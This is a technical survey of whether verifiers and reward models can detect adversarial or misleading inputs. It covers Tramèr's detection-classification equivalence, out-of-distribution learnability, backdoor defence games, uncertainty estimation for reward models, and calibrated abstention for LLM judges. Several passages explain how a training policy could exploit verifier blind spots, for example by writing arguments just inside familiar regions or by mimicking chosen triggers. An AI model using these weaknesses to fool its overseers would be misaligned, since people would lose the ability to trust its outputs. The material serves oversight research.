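Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, compares a classifier, which always returns a label, with a detector, which may also abstain. An adversary takes an ordinary input $x$ with true label $y$ and replaces it with any $\hat{x}$ within distance $\epsilon$. The classifier is robust on $x$ if it gives every such $\hat{x}$ the label $y$. The detector is robust on $x$ if it labels $x$ itself correctly and, for every such $\hat{x}$, either answers $y$ or abstains. Writing $\bot$ for abstention, the share of ordinary inputs on which a detector $f$ fails is

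$$R^{\epsilon}_{\text{adv-det}}(f) = E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{d(x,\hat{x}) \le \epsilon} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x) \neq y \ \text{ or } \ f(\hat{x}) \notin \{y, \bot\}\big]\Big].$$

Abstaining on an unaltered input counts as a failure, so a detector cannot do well by abstaining on everything.

Tramèr proves that one can turn a detector with failure rate $\beta$ at distance $\epsilon$ into a classifier that never abstains and has failure rate at most $\beta$ at distance $\epsilon/2$. The classifier labels an input $\hat{x}$ as follows.

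1. Run the detector on $\hat{x}$. If it returns a label, output that label.
2. If it abstains, search the inputs within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for one that the detector does label, and output that label.
3. If there is no such input, guess.

To see why this works, suppose the detector is robust on $x$ and the adversary has moved $x$ by at most $\epsilon/2$ to reach $\hat{x}$. If the detector abstains on $\hat{x}$, the search must succeed, because $x$ itself is within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ and the detector labels $x$. The search may find some other input $x'$ first. By the triangle inequality, which states that a detour is never shorter than the direct route,

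$$d(x,x') \le d(x,\hat{x}) + d(\hat{x},x') \le \epsilon/2 + \epsilon/2 = \epsilon.$$

Within $\epsilon$ of $x$, the detector either outputs $y$ or abstains. It did not abstain on $x'$, so it output $y$ there, and the classifier is correct.

Error-correcting codes work the same way. Suppose a sender transmits 1 as 111 and 0 as 000. If noise flips one or two digits, the receiver gets neither 111 nor 000 and knows that the message has changed. If noise flips only one digit, the receiver can also repair the message by choosing the nearer codeword, so 110 becomes 111. In general, a code can correct half as many errors as it can detect.

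Conversely, a classifier that is robust at distance $\epsilon/2$ can be turned into a detector that is robust at distance $\epsilon$. The detector abstains on $\hat{x}$ whenever some input within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ gets a different label from $\hat{x}$, and otherwise returns the classifier's label. If the classifier is robust on an ordinary input $x$ with true label $y$, no such input exists near $x$, so the detector answers correctly. If an adversary moves $x$ by up to $\epsilon$ to $\hat{x}$, some halfway point is within $\epsilon/2$ of both. The classifier labels that point $y$, so the detector abstains if the classifier gives $\hat{x}$ any other label. Leaving computation aside, the option to abstain therefore doubles the distance at which robustness is achievable.

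### Computing time and training data

The search in step 2 makes the constructed classifier impractical. A small colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, and the search covers every permitted combination of changes to them. When the detector is a neural network, this is a non-convex optimization problem that nobody knows how to solve efficiently. But the construction needs no new training data, because it uses the trained detector unchanged and only adds computation when an input arrives. It therefore preserves sample complexity (the number of training examples needed for a given error rate) but not computational complexity.

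Tramèr argues that the result is informative despite the inefficiency, because lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than lack of computing power does. He cites a proof that, on a synthetic task, greater robustness requires more data regardless of computation. Standard robust training also reaches 100% robust accuracy on the training images of CIFAR-10, a common set of small photographs in ten categories, so the problem is that this robustness fails to generalize to new images. He accepts that unlimited computation could produce more robust classifiers, but knows of no method that would exploit it.

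He used the theorem to check the published results of 14 detectors. For 12 of them, the reported performance implied a classifier far more robust than the best one known. One of the 12 came from *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017), which argued that adversarially altered images come from a different distribution than ordinary ones, so statistical tests can find them.

The comparisons on CIFAR-10 date from 2021 and 2022, and the records may have been beaten since. In 2019, Miller and colleagues reported that their detector handled 75% of images correctly when an attacker could move them by up to 2.9 in Euclidean distance. If so, the theorem implies that a classifier could reach 75% robust accuracy at half that distance, 1.45, where the best classifier had 30%. For another detector, the corresponding figures were 56% and 10%. Most of the 14 evaluations used fixed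 attacks that were not adapted to the detector, and other researchers later broke many of these detectors with stronger attacks. Results with mathematically proven robustness agreed with the theorem. A certified classifier achieved 39% robust accuracy for changes of up to 4/255 per pixel, and a certified detector achieved 37% for changes of up to 8/255.

The theorem does not cover one of the 2017 claims, because the statistical test flagged sets of 10 to 100 images and the theorem is about verdicts on single inputs. Similarly, a developer could notice that a batch of a policy's arguments has shifted without being able to tell which arguments are wrong.

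### From pixels to arguments

The theorem holds for any metric, meaning any measure of distance that obeys the triangle inequality and a few simpler rules. The obvious metric for text, the number of characters changed, is of little use here because flipping a single inequality sign can turn a valid proof into an invalid one. If both versions occur among ordinary arguments, no detector can be robust on both at a distance of one. It must label the invalid version wrong to be robust on that version, but it must label the same version correct or abstain on it to be robust on the valid one, because the invalid version is also an altered copy of the valid one. If ordinary arguments came only in such pairs, with both versions equally common, every detector would fail on at least half of them, and the theorem would guarantee nothing better than guessing.

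A better distance would count rewrites that leave the reasoning intact, such as renaming a variable or paraphrasing a sentence. This count obeys the triangle inequality because one series of rewrites can follow another. Tramèr's theorem then applies to a policy that disguises an argument the verifier could judge in its plain form. If a verifier is always right or abstains within ten rewrites of an ordinary argument, it could be used to build one that is always right within five. The new verifier would search the versions within five rewrites of the argument it is given until one gets a verdict, which would be the right one. With 100 possible rewrites at each step, the search would cover up to ten billion versions, but it need not be complete to be useful. A language model could propose a few restatements within that range, and the verifier could abstain if none of them got a verdict. The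 restatements would have to preserve the argument, including its flaws.

The theorem does not cover a wrong argument that restates nothing in the ordinary set, because such an argument has no known starting point and no radius around it. Developers worry most about this case, in which a policy finds a new kind of misleading argument. Tramèr notes a similar gap for adversarial patches, which are stickers that an attacker places somewhere in an image. Patch size breaks the triangle inequality, because two small patches in opposite corners do not add up to one patch of twice the size.

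The theorem also requires correct verdicts on ordinary inputs. If a verifier abstains on 40% of ordinary arguments, the constructed classifier has a guarantee on at most the other 60%. A very cautious verifier might therefore never be confidently wrong, but its existence wouldn't imply that anyone could build a good judge. The theorem rules out large gains from abstention only if the verifier also rarely abstains on ordinary arguments.

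### What a perfect novelty detector would miss

People can probably recognize that something is unfamiliar without knowing whether it is true. A mathematician who receives a proof from an unfamiliar field can tell that the field is unfamiliar without knowing whether the proof is valid. Tramèr's theorem is consistent with this idea but limits how far it extends. If a novelty detector could flag every slightly altered photograph, adding it to an ordinary classifier would produce a robust detector, and therefore a robust classifier at half the distance. Novelty detection must therefore be hard for inputs very close to familiar ones, though it may still be easy for distant ones.

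Even a perfect novelty detector would not prevent every error. The table shows what happens to four kinds of argument when the detector blocks every unfamiliar argument and passes the rest to a verifier.

| | Correct argument | Wrong argument |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar** | Reaches the verifier, which may wrongly reject it | Reaches the verifier, which may wrongly accept it |
| **Unfamiliar** | Blocked, even if the verifier would have accepted it | Blocked, whether or not it would have fooled the verifier |

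In the invented example with 1,000 arguments, abstaining on everything unfamiliar halved the number of errors, but it also discarded 130 correct verdicts. The remaining errors all concern familiar arguments, so improving the novelty detector would not remove any of them.

Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, define a transferable attack as an efficient method for producing inputs that fool every efficient defender and that no efficient test can distinguish from ordinary data. A practical novelty detector therefore cannot detect these inputs. The paper constructs such an attack using encryption that allows computation on encrypted data. It also proves that every learning task has at least one of three things: a transferable attack, a defence, or a watermark (a hidden mark that identifies a model). Tasks of bounded VC dimension always allow a defence. The example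 of an attack is artificial, however, and does not show that misleading arguments in prose are also indistinguishable from ordinary ones.

A result in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) is more encouraging for verifiers. Under several cryptographic assumptions, the paper proves that a defence that does extra computation after seeing the input can be strictly stronger than every defence that is a fixed, published model. If the attacker has quadratically more computing power than the defender, every learnable classification task has either a transferable attack or a defence. For generative tasks, this dichotomy fails when the gap is smaller than quadratic.

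### Unusual inputs and likely errors

A verifier could instead abstain when it is likely to be wrong, whether or not the input is unusual. Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argue for this rule in *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart*, noting that classifiers trained on adversarial CIFAR-10 images label more than half of such images correctly, so abstaining on all of them would discard many right answers.

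They also measured how much a perfect warning signal would help. Their robustly trained classifier was right on 53.6% of attacked images. They then let it abstain, provided it rejected no more than 5% of the images it classified correctly. Accuracy on the remaining images rose to only 57.2% when it abstained based on its own confidence, but to 88.8% when it abstained based on the probability it gave to the true label. No deployed system can use the second signal, because computing it requires the right answer.

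Spotting errors and judging are even more closely linked when a verifier can only accept or reject. If a second model could tell exactly when the verifier was wrong, a developer could reverse those verdicts and have a perfect judge, so perfect error detection is as hard as perfect judging. An imperfect error detector can still be useful, but when it puts the chance of an error above one half, reversing the verdict is more accurate than keeping it. Novelty detection does not imply an ability to judge, since knowing that an argument is unfamiliar does not show which verdict is right. For this reason, it might be easier than error detection, but it also does less.

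Pang and colleagues train a second output to estimate the missing signal. They prove that it separates right from wrong answers if its error is small enough and the classifier is confident enough. For example, an error of at most 0.25 is sufficient when confidence exceeds two-thirds. They argue that learning this output could be easier than learning a robust classifier. But the estimate has to be accurate on inputs the attacker chooses, and an attacker who knows about the second output will try to fool it too.

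### When novelty detection is learnable

Learning theorists study novelty detection as out-of-distribution detection. The learner sees examples from one distribution. Later inputs come from both that distribution and an unseen one, and the learner must flag those from the unseen one. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, call the task learnable if some algorithm's error approaches the lowest achievable error as the sample grows, at a rate that holds for every permitted pair of distributions. They prove that the task is not learnable when all pairs are permitted. When the two distributions overlap, the same input can come from either, so no detector can classify it correctly every time.

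Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, prove that detection can be impossible even when familiar and novel inputs don't overlap and the learner can take as many examples as it likes, with no limit fixed in advance. Suppose familiar inputs can be any number between 0 and 1 except one, and every novel input is that missing number. The learner can't identify the missing number from any finite sample. It can either flag every number it has not seen, including almost every new familiar input, or let the novel input through. If a fifth of inputs are novel, no method can guarantee an error rate below 16% for every non-overlapping pair of familiar and novel distributions, while calling everything familiar gives 20%. The example needs only functions with a VC dimension of 1. Low VC dimension was enough for PQ learning, but there the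 learner had labels and saw the test inputs.

Detection becomes possible if every novel input lies more than a known distance $\tau$ from all familiar ones. Garov and Chaudhuri's algorithm draws a ball of radius $\tau$ around each example and flags everything outside the balls. It flags every novel input, because none lies inside a ball, and it wrongly flags fewer familiar inputs as examples accumulate. The algorithm uses no labels, so it can detect novelty without knowing the correct answers.

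Covering the familiar inputs can take a very large number of examples. If those inputs fill a ten-dimensional cube with sides ten times as long as $\tau$, covering it takes at least 3.9 billion balls, and the number grows exponentially with the dimension. Real data usually occupy a much smaller part of the space, which reduces the number needed. The guaranteed gap is harder to justify for a policy in training, because the policy gains by writing arguments that lie just inside the balls, and those arguments can be wrong.

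Garov and Chaudhuri can replace the gap with a smoothness condition on either distribution, provided that the two distributions do not overlap. Here it is safer to rely on a condition on the familiar distribution, because the policy cannot change the training data but can concentrate its own outputs on a single type of argument. If the policy imitates familiar arguments closely enough, however, the distributions overlap and the impossibility result of Fang and colleagues applies.

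Fang and colleagues also give a positive result that seems to fit language models. For distributions that do not overlap and detectors built from standard neural networks, the task is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite, as it is for texts of limited length. But a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{4699}$ texts of 1,000 tokens, so the result gives no practical assurance. In the simplest case, where the detector only separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs, their theorem also requires a model that can represent almost every possible way of dividing the inputs.

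Practical detectors usually rely on the features or confidence of a network trained for another task. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) consider this a basic mistake in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They trained a network to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. A standard measure of distance between features separated the dogs from the familiar images with a score of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The network had never needed to learn how dogs differ from cats. Selecting the most useful features for a particular set of unfamiliar images improved detection by more than ten points on average, but features selected for one set made detection worse on others. Li and colleagues report that larger models and ensembles do not remove the mismatch between the training task and detection.

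A verifier trained to predict human approval has the same weakness. It learns whatever features predict approval, and a new kind of misleading argument may have those features too. The verifier would then fail to detect that the argument is unlike anything in its training data, so in practice the argument would belong in the top row of the table.

### Random triggers and chosen ones

In one formal setting, detecting a bad input is provably easier than learning the right answers. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) describes a game about backdoors, which are hidden changes that make a model misbehave on a special input called the trigger. An attacker picks a function and a distribution of inputs. The attacker then receives a trigger drawn at random from that distribution and alters the function so that its output changes on the trigger,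 but on no more than a tiny share $\epsilon$ of inputs overall. A defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and must say which.

With unlimited computing time, the defender's success depends on the VC dimension $d$ of the class of functions, much as learning does. The defender's lowest possible chance of failure is roughly proportional to $d\epsilon$. With limited time, any class that a fast algorithm can learn also has a fast defence, but the reverse is not true. Decision trees, which classify an input through a series of yes-or-no questions, are the natural example. When inputs are uniformly random, defending a decision tree takes only as long as running it once.

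Suppose the original tree classifies the trigger after 10 questions, and the altered tree differs from it on at most one input in $2^{40}$, or about a trillion. If the two trees disagree on the trigger, they also disagree on every input that gives the same answers as the trigger to every question either tree asks about it. For such inputs to be that rare, the altered tree must ask at least 30 questions about the trigger. In a tree with 1,000 endpoints, fewer than one random input in a million is asked that many questions. The defender can therefore flag any input that takes an unusually long path through the tree, without knowing the correct output.

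This defence depends on the trigger being random. Christiano and colleagues explain that if the attacker could choose the trigger, they could too easily insert an undetectable backdoor, because nothing would distinguish the original function from the altered one. Training selects an argument because the verifier is wrong about it, so a policy's exploits resemble chosen triggers more than random ones.

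A defender can also sometimes judge an input correctly without being able to detect that it is unusual. Christiano and colleagues contrast their game with the setting of *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2025), where the defender only has to produce accurate outputs, not recognize the trigger. Efficient defences exist in that setting for functions that are close to linear or polynomial. If $f$ is linear except on a few corrupted inputs, a defender can compute $f(x+r) - f(r)$ for a random $r$ and will almost always get the right value for $x$, without learning whether $x$ was corrupted. This method needs an exact rule that connects the answer for one input to the answers for random others, and no such rule is known for arguments in prose.

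## Tests on fixed data of whether verifiers know when they may be wrong

An abstaining verifier needs a signal that rises when its verdict is likely to be wrong. The theorems don't establish how good such signals are in practice, so researchers have to measure them. The simplest way is to use a fixed set of outputs with known labels. These tests are easier than training because no policy is searching for the verifier's mistakes. A verifier that fails them is therefore unlikely to withstand a policy that is, and passing them doesn't rule out that a policy could exploit it.

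### Ignorance and label noise

A reward model may give two answers an equal chance of being preferred because raters are evenly split or because it has seen nothing like them in training. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of ways to estimate the uncertainty of reward models, separates the two with a standard formula. Let $Y$ be 1 if a rater prefers the first answer of a pair $X$, and let $\theta$ be the model's parameters, which the data leave partly undetermined. Then

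$$\mathrm{Var}[Y \mid X] = \mathrm{Var}_\theta\big(E[Y \mid X, \theta]\big) + E_\theta\big(\mathrm{Var}[Y \mid X, \theta]\big).$$

The first term is epistemic uncertainty and the second is noise in the labels. Suppose two models fit the training data equally well. If both predict a probability of 50%, the first term is 0 and the second is 0.25. If one predicts 90% and the other 10%, the average is still 50% and the total is 0.25, but 0.16 of it is epistemic. You can't tell these cases apart from a single model's predicted probability.

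Under the Bradley–Terry model, all the noise is in the rater's choice, so any uncertainty about the score is epistemic.

### Methods of estimating epistemic uncertainty

The most direct way to estimate uncertainty is to train several reward models separately, with different random seeds and perhaps different resamples of the data, and take the standard deviation of their scores. Each added model requires more computation, so researchers usually share one pretrained language model and vary a small part of it. The shared model can turn each answer into a list of numbers (an embedding), which several small networks ("heads") each convert into a score. Alternatively, each reward model can have its own low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small set of extra parameters spread through the shared model's layers, so that the reward models can also differ in how they process the text. Monte Carlo dropout needs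 only one trained model. It scores each answer several times, switching off a random selection of the model's internal units each time, and uses the spread of the scores as the uncertainty.

Comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so two ensemble members could agree on every comparison and still give scores that are far apart. The standard deviation would then be large even though the members agree. *RewardUQ* therefore adds a term to its ensembles' training objective that pulls scores towards zero. Another term keeps each member close to its own random starting point, so that the members stay different.

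The Laplace approximation uses no ensemble. It fits a single linear score $\theta^\top z$ to the embedding $z$ and approximates the plausible values of $\theta$ by a normal distribution around the best fit. In the simplified version that *RewardUQ* tests, the uncertainty about an answer is

$$u = \sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}, \qquad H = \lambda I + \sum_i (z_i^+ - z_i^-)(z_i^+ - z_i^-)^\top,$$

where $z_i^+$ and $z_i^-$ are the embeddings of the preferred and rejected answers in comparison $i$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of a prior assumption that $\theta$ is small. The matrix $H$ records which directions the comparisons have covered. Take $\lambda = 0.01$ and an embedding of length 1 in a direction that no comparison has covered. Its uncertainty is 10. After 100 comparisons between answers that differ by 1 in that direction, it falls to about 0.1.

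Swapping $z_i^+$ and $z_i^-$ leaves $H$ unchanged, so for a given embedding this uncertainty doesn't depend on which answers the raters preferred. The method is therefore novelty detection on the embedding, and it misses any novelty that the embedding doesn't capture.

### A weak signal in 2022

Gleave and Irving (2022) ran an early test of ensembles in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*. They made several copies of a pretrained language model, replaced the last layer of each with a randomly initialized one that outputs a score, and trained the copies on human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. For each copy, they dropped a random half of the comparisons and counted the other half twice.

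Gleave and Irving first used the ensemble for active learning, which uses the model's uncertainty to choose the comparisons people label next. If disagreement among the members shows what the ensemble has yet to learn, labelling the comparisons they disagree on should help more than labelling random ones. At each step, Gleave and Irving drew 16 unlabelled comparisons and chose the one with the largest variance among the members' predictions, until they had 4,096 labels. This did not give significantly better accuracy than random choice, and two other selection rules did no better. A similar rule had helped on about three quarters of the simulated robot and Atari tasks in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*.

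The explanation could have been poor uncertainty estimates, a poor selection rule, or comparisons that were all about equally informative. To test the estimates directly, Gleave and Irving needed the true probability that a rater would prefer each summary, which can't be determined from a single human label. They therefore trained a reward model on all the human data, treated its predicted probabilities as the truth and drew new labels from them. They then trained an ensemble on part of this artificial data and compared its variance on each comparison with its actual error. The rank correlation between variance and error (1 would be a perfect match) was 0.25 with three ensemble members and reached at most 0.36, with 42 members.

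By a rough calculation, a verifier that abstains on the half of cases it is most uncertain about would still give a verdict on about a quarter of the worst tenth of its errors. This assumes that uncertainty and error have a bivariate normal distribution with a rank correlation of 0.36. Abstaining on a random half of cases would let half of those errors through, so the uncertainty signal helps, but many errors would remain for a policy to find.

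The ensemble's combined predictions were nevertheless well calibrated, meaning that summaries it gave a 70% chance of being preferred were preferred about 70% of the time. But a well-calibrated verifier may still be unable to tell correct arguments from incorrect ones. If 60% of all arguments are correct, a verifier that gives every argument a 60% chance of being correct is perfectly calibrated, but its predictions are useless for deciding where to abstain.

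Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model. Resampling the data made no significant difference, while adding members helped modestly. They suggested pretraining several language models separately, which is expensive. Their largest model had about 1.3 billion parameters, and they tested only summaries, so the exact correlation may not carry over to current verifiers.

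Active learning based on uncertainty alone still does poorly. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had 30 language models answer each prompt and used an ensemble of heads to estimate a range for each answer's score. A language-model judge compared two selected answers. They trained reward models and, separately, fine-tuned policies on these comparisons. The table shows the gain in benchmark score over the untrained starting model for three ways of selecting the pair.

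| Selected pair | Gain for reward models | Gain for policies |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.278 | 0.046 |
| Most uncertain comparison | 0.297 | 0.016 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality | 0.339 | 0.120 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.02 for reward models and 0.008 for policies as insignificant. By that standard, choosing the most uncertain comparison was no better than random for reward models and clearly worse for policies. Their explanation for the advantage of large gaps is that an obvious difference in quality gives a less noisy training signal than a small one. A failure of active learning is therefore weak evidence that the uncertainty estimates are bad, since a model may learn little from the comparisons it is least sure about. The low correlation that Gleave and Irving measured is more direct evidence.

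### Confident and unconfident errors

*RewardUQ* compares four of the methods described above: 20 heads on a frozen language model, eight low-rank adapters, dropout with 20 random masks, and the Laplace approximation. Each method gives an answer a score $r$ and an uncertainty $u$, which define a range from $r - \beta u$ to $r + \beta u$ for some constant $\beta$. A prediction counts as confident if the two answers' ranges don't overlap, and as true if people preferred the answer with the higher score. Every comparison therefore falls into one of four groups. The numbers here are invented.

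| | Confident | Unconfident |
|---|---|---|
| **True** | 480 | 320 |
| **False** | 40 | 160 |

If the verifier abstained whenever it was unconfident, it would answer 52% of comparisons (its coverage) and get 7.7% of those wrong (its selective risk, 40 of 520), compared with 20% if it always answered.

To rank the methods, *RewardUQ* combines these counts into one score. Let $T$ and $F$ be the numbers of true and false predictions, and $CT$ and $CF$ the numbers of confident ones among them. The score is

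$$RS_\alpha = \frac{CT}{T + \alpha F} - \frac{CF}{F + \alpha T}.$$

With $\alpha = 0$, the score is the share of true predictions that are confident minus the share of false predictions that are confident, which is $0.6 - 0.2 = 0.4$ in the example. A verifier that was confident at random would score about 0, however accurate it was. With $\alpha = 1$, both terms are shares of all comparisons, so accuracy matters much more. *RewardUQ* uses $\alpha = 0.2$, which gives 0.46 in the example.

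Verifiers with the same ranking score can differ in selective risk. At $\alpha = 0$, a verifier that is confident on 40 of 100 true predictions and 2 of 10 false ones scores 0.2, and so does one that is confident on 70 of the true predictions and 5 of the false ones. The selective risk is 4.8% for the first and 6.7% for the second.

Calibration is a separate measure. *RewardUQ* sorts comparisons into bins by predicted probability and averages the gap between the predicted and the observed frequency, weighting each bin by its size. For the upper and lower limits on a probability, only violations count:

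$$\text{EBCE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n} \max\big(\text{lower limit}(B_m) - \text{frequency}(B_m),\ 0\big),$$

where $B_m$ is one of the bins and $n$ is the number of comparisons. Upper limits give the same result, because an upper limit on the chance that A beats B is also a lower limit on the chance that B beats A. A verifier could get a perfect EBCE by always giving limits of 0 and 1, so a low value means little unless the verifier is also often confident.

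*RewardUQ* trained the methods on three datasets of about 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons and tested them on RewardBench, a standard collection of answer pairs. With base models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, all four methods had calibration errors below 0.1 for predictions and below 0.01 for limits. Across all settings, the error for limits was mostly below 0.04, but it rose sharply for the heads on a generic 32-billion-parameter model. The Laplace approximation had the best ranking score in most settings, but the heads beat it when trained on the smallest dataset.

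### Why the starting model matters most

The size of the base model and its earlier training affected the results more than the choice of method did. *RewardUQ* started either from Qwen 3, a family of general-purpose language models, or from Skywork reward models, which are Qwen 3 models further trained on about 26 million comparisons. The heads and the Laplace approximation benefited most from the Skywork models. Both work on frozen embeddings, so they can use only the distinctions the base model already represents, and a general-purpose model may not represent what makes one answer better than another. When the base model was general-purpose, adapters and dropout did better because they also adjusted the language model itself. According to *RewardUQ*, most earlier studies started from general-purpose models.

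Starting from a Skywork model is like adding millions of comparisons to the training data. It raised the share of correct predictions and the share that were both correct and confident. Part of the gain may come from the verifier having less to be uncertain about, rather than from it recognizing its errors better.

Gains in the ranking score shrank as models grew. Confident correct predictions increased faster than confident errors decreased, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence in larger models. This is discouraging for abstention, because confident errors are the ones a policy can exploit. The Laplace approximation's strong results are more encouraging, since they suggest that novelty in a suitable embedding can predict errors about as well as disagreement among heads does, at least on pairs that no one selected to fool the verifier. *RewardUQ* trained no policy against its reward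 models, so these results don't show which method would hold up best as a training reward.

### Language-model judges with a calibrated threshold

*Trust or Escalate* introduced a way to set the confidence threshold below which a language-model judge abstains, so that its verdicts agree with human ones at a guaranteed rate. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, extended the method from pairs of answers to larger sets. To estimate confidence, they prompt the judge five times with different sets of example judgments, to simulate five annotators, and average the probabilities it assigns to each answer.

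Calibration requires a target disagreement rate $\varepsilon$, a failure probability $\delta$, and human verdicts on a sample of comparisons.

1. Start with a very strict threshold. Count the comparisons that the judge answers, $N$, and those on which it disagrees with people, $Y$.
2. Find the highest disagreement rate compatible with these counts. This is the largest $r$ for which $Y$ or fewer disagreements in $N$ cases would still have a probability of at least $\delta$.
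3. If $r$ is at most $\varepsilon$, the threshold passes. Lower it slightly and repeat.
4. Stop at the first failure and use the last threshold that passed.

With $\delta = 10\%$ and a target disagreement rate of at most 5%, a judge just passes if it answers 45 comparisons with no disagreements. Ten disagreements in 200 answers are too many, even though the observed rate is exactly 5%, because true rates up to about 7.6% are compatible with that result. Testing the thresholds in a fixed order avoids the need for stronger evidence at each one, which testing many at once would normally require.

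With probability at least $1 - \delta$ over the calibration sample, the judge will disagree with people on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the future comparisons it answers. This guarantee bounds selective risk, which is an average, so the judge can still make some confident errors. The guarantee does not bound coverage, and it applies to agreement with people rather than correctness.

### Confidence with many candidates

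In best-of-n sampling, the judge picks the best of many answers rather than the better of two. Li and colleagues found that a stricter threshold then improves agreement with people much less reliably. One reason is that the judge's probabilities must sum to 1, so every added candidate takes some probability from the others, including the best one. Another is that more candidates usually include more close rivals. In their simulation, each inferior candidate has a 20% chance of being nearly as good as the best, so the average number of close rivals rises from 0.2 with two candidates to 3.8 with 20. The top candidate's probability therefore depends on how many rivals share the total as well as on whether the judge has picked the right one.

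To measure this on real data, they compared agreement at 20 thresholds and counted how often a stricter threshold gave lower agreement than a looser one. This should never happen if confidence tracks error, and it would happen about half the time if confidence were uninformative. For a 72-billion-parameter judge choosing among summaries, it happened for 14% of pairs of thresholds with five candidates, 24% with ten and 34% with 20. For an 8-billion-parameter judge choosing among 20 chatbot answers, it happened for 46% of pairs, which is close to the rate expected if confidence were uninformative.

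Their remedy has two stages. They first use the calibration data to choose a shortlist length $k$ such that the answer people preferred was among the judge's top $k$ at least 90% of the time, with a small correction for sample size. This is a form of conformal prediction, which assumes exchangeability, meaning that the new case and the calibration cases were equally likely to have come in any order. If so, the judge is no more likely to rank the preferred answer unusually low in the new case than in any calibration case, and the shortlist contains that answer with at least 90% probability. The judge then picks one answer from the shortlist or abstains, using a threshold calibrated as before. With a 10% risk at each stage, the guaranteed agreement is $0.9 \times 0.9 = 81\%$. This combined guarantee also assumes that the shortlist misses the preferred answer no more often when the judge is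 confident, which Li and colleagues tested but did not prove.

In a test on ten candidate summaries, a 120-billion-parameter judge agreed with people 58% of the time when it had to answer. When it could abstain, the target was 81% agreement. With one stage, the judge answered 56% of cases and met the target in 76% of 1,000 random splits of the data. With two stages, it answered 70% of cases and met the target in 97% of the splits.

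The failures of the one-stage method are larger than expected from the mathematics. Testing thresholds in a fixed order limits the chance of a wrong certificate to $\delta$ even if agreement doesn't rise steadily with confidence. An irregular relation between the two should make the procedure stop early and lose coverage, but not break its guarantee. Part of the shortfall may be sampling noise, because a split counted as a failure whenever agreement in its own test half fell below 81%. But for the 8-billion-parameter judge, one-stage agreement on summaries averaged only 77% to 80% over all the splits, which noise alone is unlikely to explain.

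In best-of-n sampling, increasing the number of candidates strengthens the optimization against the judge. The judge's confidence therefore becomes less informative as this optimization increases, even when no candidate was written to exploit the judge.

### Feedback on abstained cases

A threshold set in advance may become too strict or too loose as a policy changes. *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) adjusts the threshold continuously. In its setting, an organization such as a hospital runs a regularly updated model, and a program checks each output against fixed rules. The model's confidence is the share of five sampled answers that agree. A controller releases an output only if confidence is high enough, and must keep the share of released outputs that fail the check below a limit $\alpha$.

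The controller keeps a running total for each candidate threshold, as if betting that the threshold is safe. The total starts at 1. Whenever an output's confidence meets the threshold, the controller multiplies the total by $1 + \lambda\alpha$ if the output passes the check and by $1 - \lambda(1-\alpha)$ if it fails, where $\lambda$ is the size of the bet. If the threshold is unsafe, the total can't grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches $1/\delta$ is at most $\delta$. The controller therefore certifies a threshold once its total is large enough. With $\alpha = 10\%$ and a fixed bet of 0.5, a pass multiplies the total by 1.05 and a failure by 0.55. Reaching 300, which the method requires for 15 thresholds and $\delta = 10\%$, takes 117 passes in a row.

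This works only if the controller also gets results for outputs it withholds. If it requires a confidence of 0.9 but could safely accept 0.7, it needs results for outputs between 0.7 and 0.9 to justify lowering the threshold, and it releases none of these. Khosravi and Huo explain that if the check covers only released outputs, the totals for looser thresholds never change. The controller stalls at its current threshold, although its guarantee still holds. If it has certified no threshold at all, it releases nothing and so never gets evidence. Their method therefore checks every output, including those it withholds. When that is impractical, checking a random share of all outputs is enough to prevent a stall, but checking only 5% can multiply the expected wait for a certificate by 20.

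A verifier of arguments would stall in the same way if people reviewed only the arguments it approved. Expanding its coverage safely requires correct verdicts on some of the arguments it abstains on, which are likely to be the hardest for people to judge.

### The assumption that fails when a policy adapts

The guarantees for language-model judges assume that calibration cases and new cases are exchangeable, which is false when the policy adapts to the judge. The calibration cases came from an earlier distribution, and the policy now produces more outputs like those the judge scored highly. Suppose calibration shows that confident wrong approvals make up at most 0.5% of all the policy's outputs. Best-of-32 sampling could multiply that share by at most 32, to 16%, but reinforcement learning can shift the distribution too far for any useful bound.

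A developer could restore exchangeability by freezing the policy after each update and calibrating again on a random sample of its new outputs. For a 5% target at 90% confidence, people would have to judge at least 45 answered cases per update, or 45,000 over 1,000 updates. Each update's certificate would still have up to a 10% chance of being wrong, so about 100 of the 1,000 could be wrong.

The sequential method of Khosravi and Huo doesn't need exchangeability. They tested it on policies trained further between rounds on outputs that had passed the check. In four such runs, it stayed within the limit and released at least 52% of outputs. Two methods calibrated in advance also stayed within the limit, but released only 2.8% and 14.2% in their worst runs, and a third exceeded the limit in one run. When Khosravi and Huo put fixed data into deliberately difficult orders, their method never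 exceeded the limit, but it released nothing in nine of 16 tests.

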